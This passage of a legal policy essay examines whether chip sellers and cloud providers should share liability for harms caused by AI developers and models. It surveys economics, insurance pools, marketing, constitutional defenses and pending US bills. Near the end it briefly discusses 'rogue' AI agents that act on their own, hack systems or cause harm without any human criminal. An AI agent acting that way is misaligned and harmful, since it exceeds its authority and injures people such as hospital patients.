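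Suppose a cloud provider was renting chips to OpenAI when the break-in became public. Cutting off the whole company would have stopped a service that hundreds of millions of people use, and no sensible court would require that. The provider could instead have asked how OpenAI was isolating the machines it used for dangerous tests, and refused to run more of those tests until it got an answer. That duty would be modest, but the provider would need someone who could judge whether the answer was adequate.

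Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm. That seems right, and it implies that renting out standard chips alone should rarely make a supplier liable.

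### The economics of suing suppliers

The main economic reason to sue suppliers as well is that a developer might cause more harm than it could pay for. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid damages beyond what the company is worth.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer worth $2 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth having because it would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected damages by only $100,000 a year. If money were its only concern, the developer would not buy the safeguard.

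Suppose the developer's supplier is worth $500 billion and courts would make it pay whatever the developer could not. The safeguard would then save the supplier $25 million a year in expected damages, giving it good reason to insist on the safeguard or even pay for it. If courts instead held the supplier responsible for a tenth of the harm, the saving would fall to $5 million and the incentive would disappear. Courts might well do that, since judges sometimes find liability for very large harms unfair and limit it.

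Which company the law makes liable matters when an AI developer can't pay a judgment. If only that developer is liable, nobody with money has a reason to start bargaining over the risk. A supplier that expected to be sued could charge risky developers more, require them to buy insurance, or make safety tests a condition of the contract. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain easily, they will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is liable at the start, so in theory the choice might otherwise not matter much.

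A supplier with its own money at stake might also correct for a developer's overconfidence by judging the danger for itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release powerful models will be the ones that most underestimate the danger. But suppliers would be prone to the same mistake, because a dangerous developer would tend to end up with whichever supplier worried least.

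One argument against supplier liability is that a supplier knows less than a developer about how a model was trained and tested. It may know little more than how many chips the developer used. If it cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it will charge all of them more, and the careful ones will pay for the others. Higher prices could also discourage useful work, since much of the benefit of AI goes to people other than the supplier and the developer. The largest cloud providers could absorb the risk more easily than small ones, so liability might leave fewer competitors in an industry that already has few. A developer that expects its supplier to pay might also take less care, unless the supplier can recover the money from it.

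Some critics would rely on contracts instead. The essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes that AI systems negotiate contracts dividing the risk between developers and business customers, in return for protection from tort claims. It notes that cloud companies already promise to cover some customers' losses from low-risk uses. This could work well between businesses, but the patient in the hospital has no contract with anyone in the chain. The proposal would let contracts include compensation for outsiders, though the companies negotiating them would have little reason to be generous unless lawmakers set a minimum.

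The essay also says that contracts would probably not cover catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme risks. It suggests something like the insurance scheme that Congress created for American nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and the law caps the total. The cover extends to other companies that might be liable, including the reactor's suppliers, so victims can be paid through the operator's scheme without suing each supplier.

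An AI version would require developers of the most dangerous models to carry insurance before training or releasing them. Suppliers would check for a certificate, which is much easier than judging a model. The insurance would be hard to price for the same reason the jury's calculation was hard, but a pool can at least guarantee victims some money. Until such a scheme exists, the economic case for suing suppliers is strongest for very large projects, where the possible harm is greatest and the supplier has few enough customers to question each one.

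### Does anyone market compute for misuse?

Mainstream advertising for accelerators is very different from the combat imagery in the Sandy Hook case. Nvidia's advertising is mostly about speed and cost, and Jensen Huang's best-known sales line, "The more you buy, the more you save," does not encourage anyone to break the law.

Among the large companies, the nearest thing to a parallel is Nvidia's sale of the A800 in China. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 accelerator in 2022, the company offered Chinese customers the A800, a slower version that it said met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". A year later, the government tightened the rules to cover the A800. Critics can fairly say Nvidia designed the chip to fit just inside the limit, but Nvidia was advertising that the chip was legal to buy, which is close to the opposite of wrongful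 marketing.

Smaller companies fit the gun cases much more closely. "Bulletproof" hosting firms rent servers to customers who want a host that ignores complaints. In February 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned one of them, the Russian company Zservers, which it said had advertised on cybercriminal forums and leased servers to people connected with the LockBit ransomware group. A company that sold accelerators that way would resemble the pistol maker in *Merrill*, which boasted that its products resisted fingerprints. It would also risk liability under *Cox*, since advertising to criminals is good evidence of intent.

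Most cases would be less clear. A provider might advertise accelerators with no identity checks, which would attract criminals, but also journalists, dissidents and people who dislike paperwork. A court would want evidence beyond the promise of privacy, such as where the advertisement appeared or what sales staff told customers.

Causation could be easier to prove against a cloud provider than it was against the gun maker. The plaintiffs in the Lanza case had to argue about which advertisements he might have seen. Online advertisers often record which advertisement a new customer clicked before signing up, so a cloud provider's own files might settle the question.

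### Constitutional rights and existing immunity

Gun companies can invoke the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required gun regulations to be consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. Congress also cited the Second Amendment when it passed the PLCAA. A judge may therefore worry that an expensive new duty on gun makers would make it harder for citizens to exercise a constitutional right.

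The federal Constitution does not give anyone a right to buy accelerators. Montana passed a "right to compute" law in 2025 that limits when the state government may restrict the lawful use of computing resources, but it would not obviously stop one private party from suing another for negligence.

Compute suppliers would have a stronger defense under the First Amendment, which protects speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that it covers computer source code, and a supplier could argue that a duty to refuse customers would stop some of them from creating or publishing lawful material. This objection would be serious against a rule that made providers screen what a model writes, but weak against a suit over a smuggled server or a machine carrying out a cyberattack, because the plaintiff would be complaining about conduct rather than speech. Advertising also has some protection, but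 not if it misleads people or promotes an illegal transaction.

Cloud providers may also be able to use Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating companies that provide access to a computer server as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. If a customer uses a rented server to host a defamatory page, the victim generally cannot sue the cloud provider for publishing it. Section 230 would be much less likely to bar a claim that the provider kept running machines that were attacking a hospital, because that claim would not depend on treating the provider as a publisher. Section 230 would do little for a company that only sells chips.

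Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects compute suppliers as broadly as the PLCAA protects gun makers, so suppliers would rely mainly on the ordinary rules on duty and causation for their defense.

### What Congress might change

Several proposals would change who pays for harm caused by AI. Most focus on developers, and compute suppliers are only borderline cases under the definitions.

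The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, would shield developers from liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

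The RISE bill defines "developer" to include anyone who "substantially contributes" to creating an AI product, so a cloud provider whose engineers helped build one might try to claim the immunity. A company that only supplied chips would struggle to claim it. Even if a supplier qualified, the immunity would not cover the claims that matter most here, such as those over a gang's attack on a hospital, because the gang is not a professional using the product to serve a client. AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction.

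The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead let people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or an unreasonably dangerous product. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so a hospital that lost money could avoid the limits that negligence law often places on claims for purely financial loss.

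Chip sellers would probably fall outside the bill, because it defines the AI systems it covers as software and similar tools that may work with "other hardware". Cloud providers would need to check whether they count as a "deployer", meaning someone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or for others. Amazon, for example, lets its cloud customers use Anthropic's Claude models through its own service, and a court could easily call that deployment. A provider that rents out bare machines could argue that its customer operates the system.

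A deployer would usually be liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer was insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. This exception is meant to address the judgment-proof problem. A cloud service that offered a foreign company's model might have to pay for a defect it did not create and could not easily have found. It could then try to recover the money from the developer, but it would get little if the developer was insolvent. The rule would at least give cloud services a reason to be careful about whose models they offer.

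The White House has also proposed something like a liability shield. Its March 2026 framework asked Congress to stop states from punishing AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted in Engadget's *The White House proposes new AI policy framework that supersedes state laws*). In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) compared the idea to the PLCAA and Section 230. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* notes that, unlike Section 230, the proposal is framed as a limit on state-law penalties. The wording leaves it unclear whether damages in an ordinary negligence suit would count as a penalty.

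The proposal's literal wording would protect developers but not their suppliers, because a company that rents out chips has no model of its own in the case. The hospital patient might be able to sue the company that supplied the developer's servers but not the developer whose model the gang used. That would be strange, since the developer is usually better able to prevent misuse of its model. If Congress wants a liability shield, it should at least decide deliberately whether the shield covers suppliers.

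By October the administration's emphasis had changed. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Experts doubted that existing law covers agents that act on their own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration's March and October positions are compatible, because the March proposal concerned crimes by other people, and a rogue agent may cause harm without any human criminal.

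A bill in Congress from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A company that only rents out machines is not a developer, and it would have a good argument that it is not the operator either.

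A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares that depend on each one's contribution. It would also void business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto others. A cloud platform that offers customers a developer's model could plausibly be a distributor, but the company that sold the platform its chips probably could not.

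Federal preemption might affect suppliers more than any of these definitions. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A later Senate draft would pair a duty of care for AI companies with a similar override (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Ordinary negligence law isn't specific to AI, so it might survive either override. A state law requiring compute suppliers to adopt "reasonable controls", on the model of New York's gun law, would be much more vulnerable. Congress could therefore block state laws modeled on the gun statutes before states try to pass them.

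Any of these bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that many more are planned. Their drafters could settle much of the uncertainty about compute suppliers by specifying whether "developer", "deployer" and "distributor" include a company that supplies only the chips.
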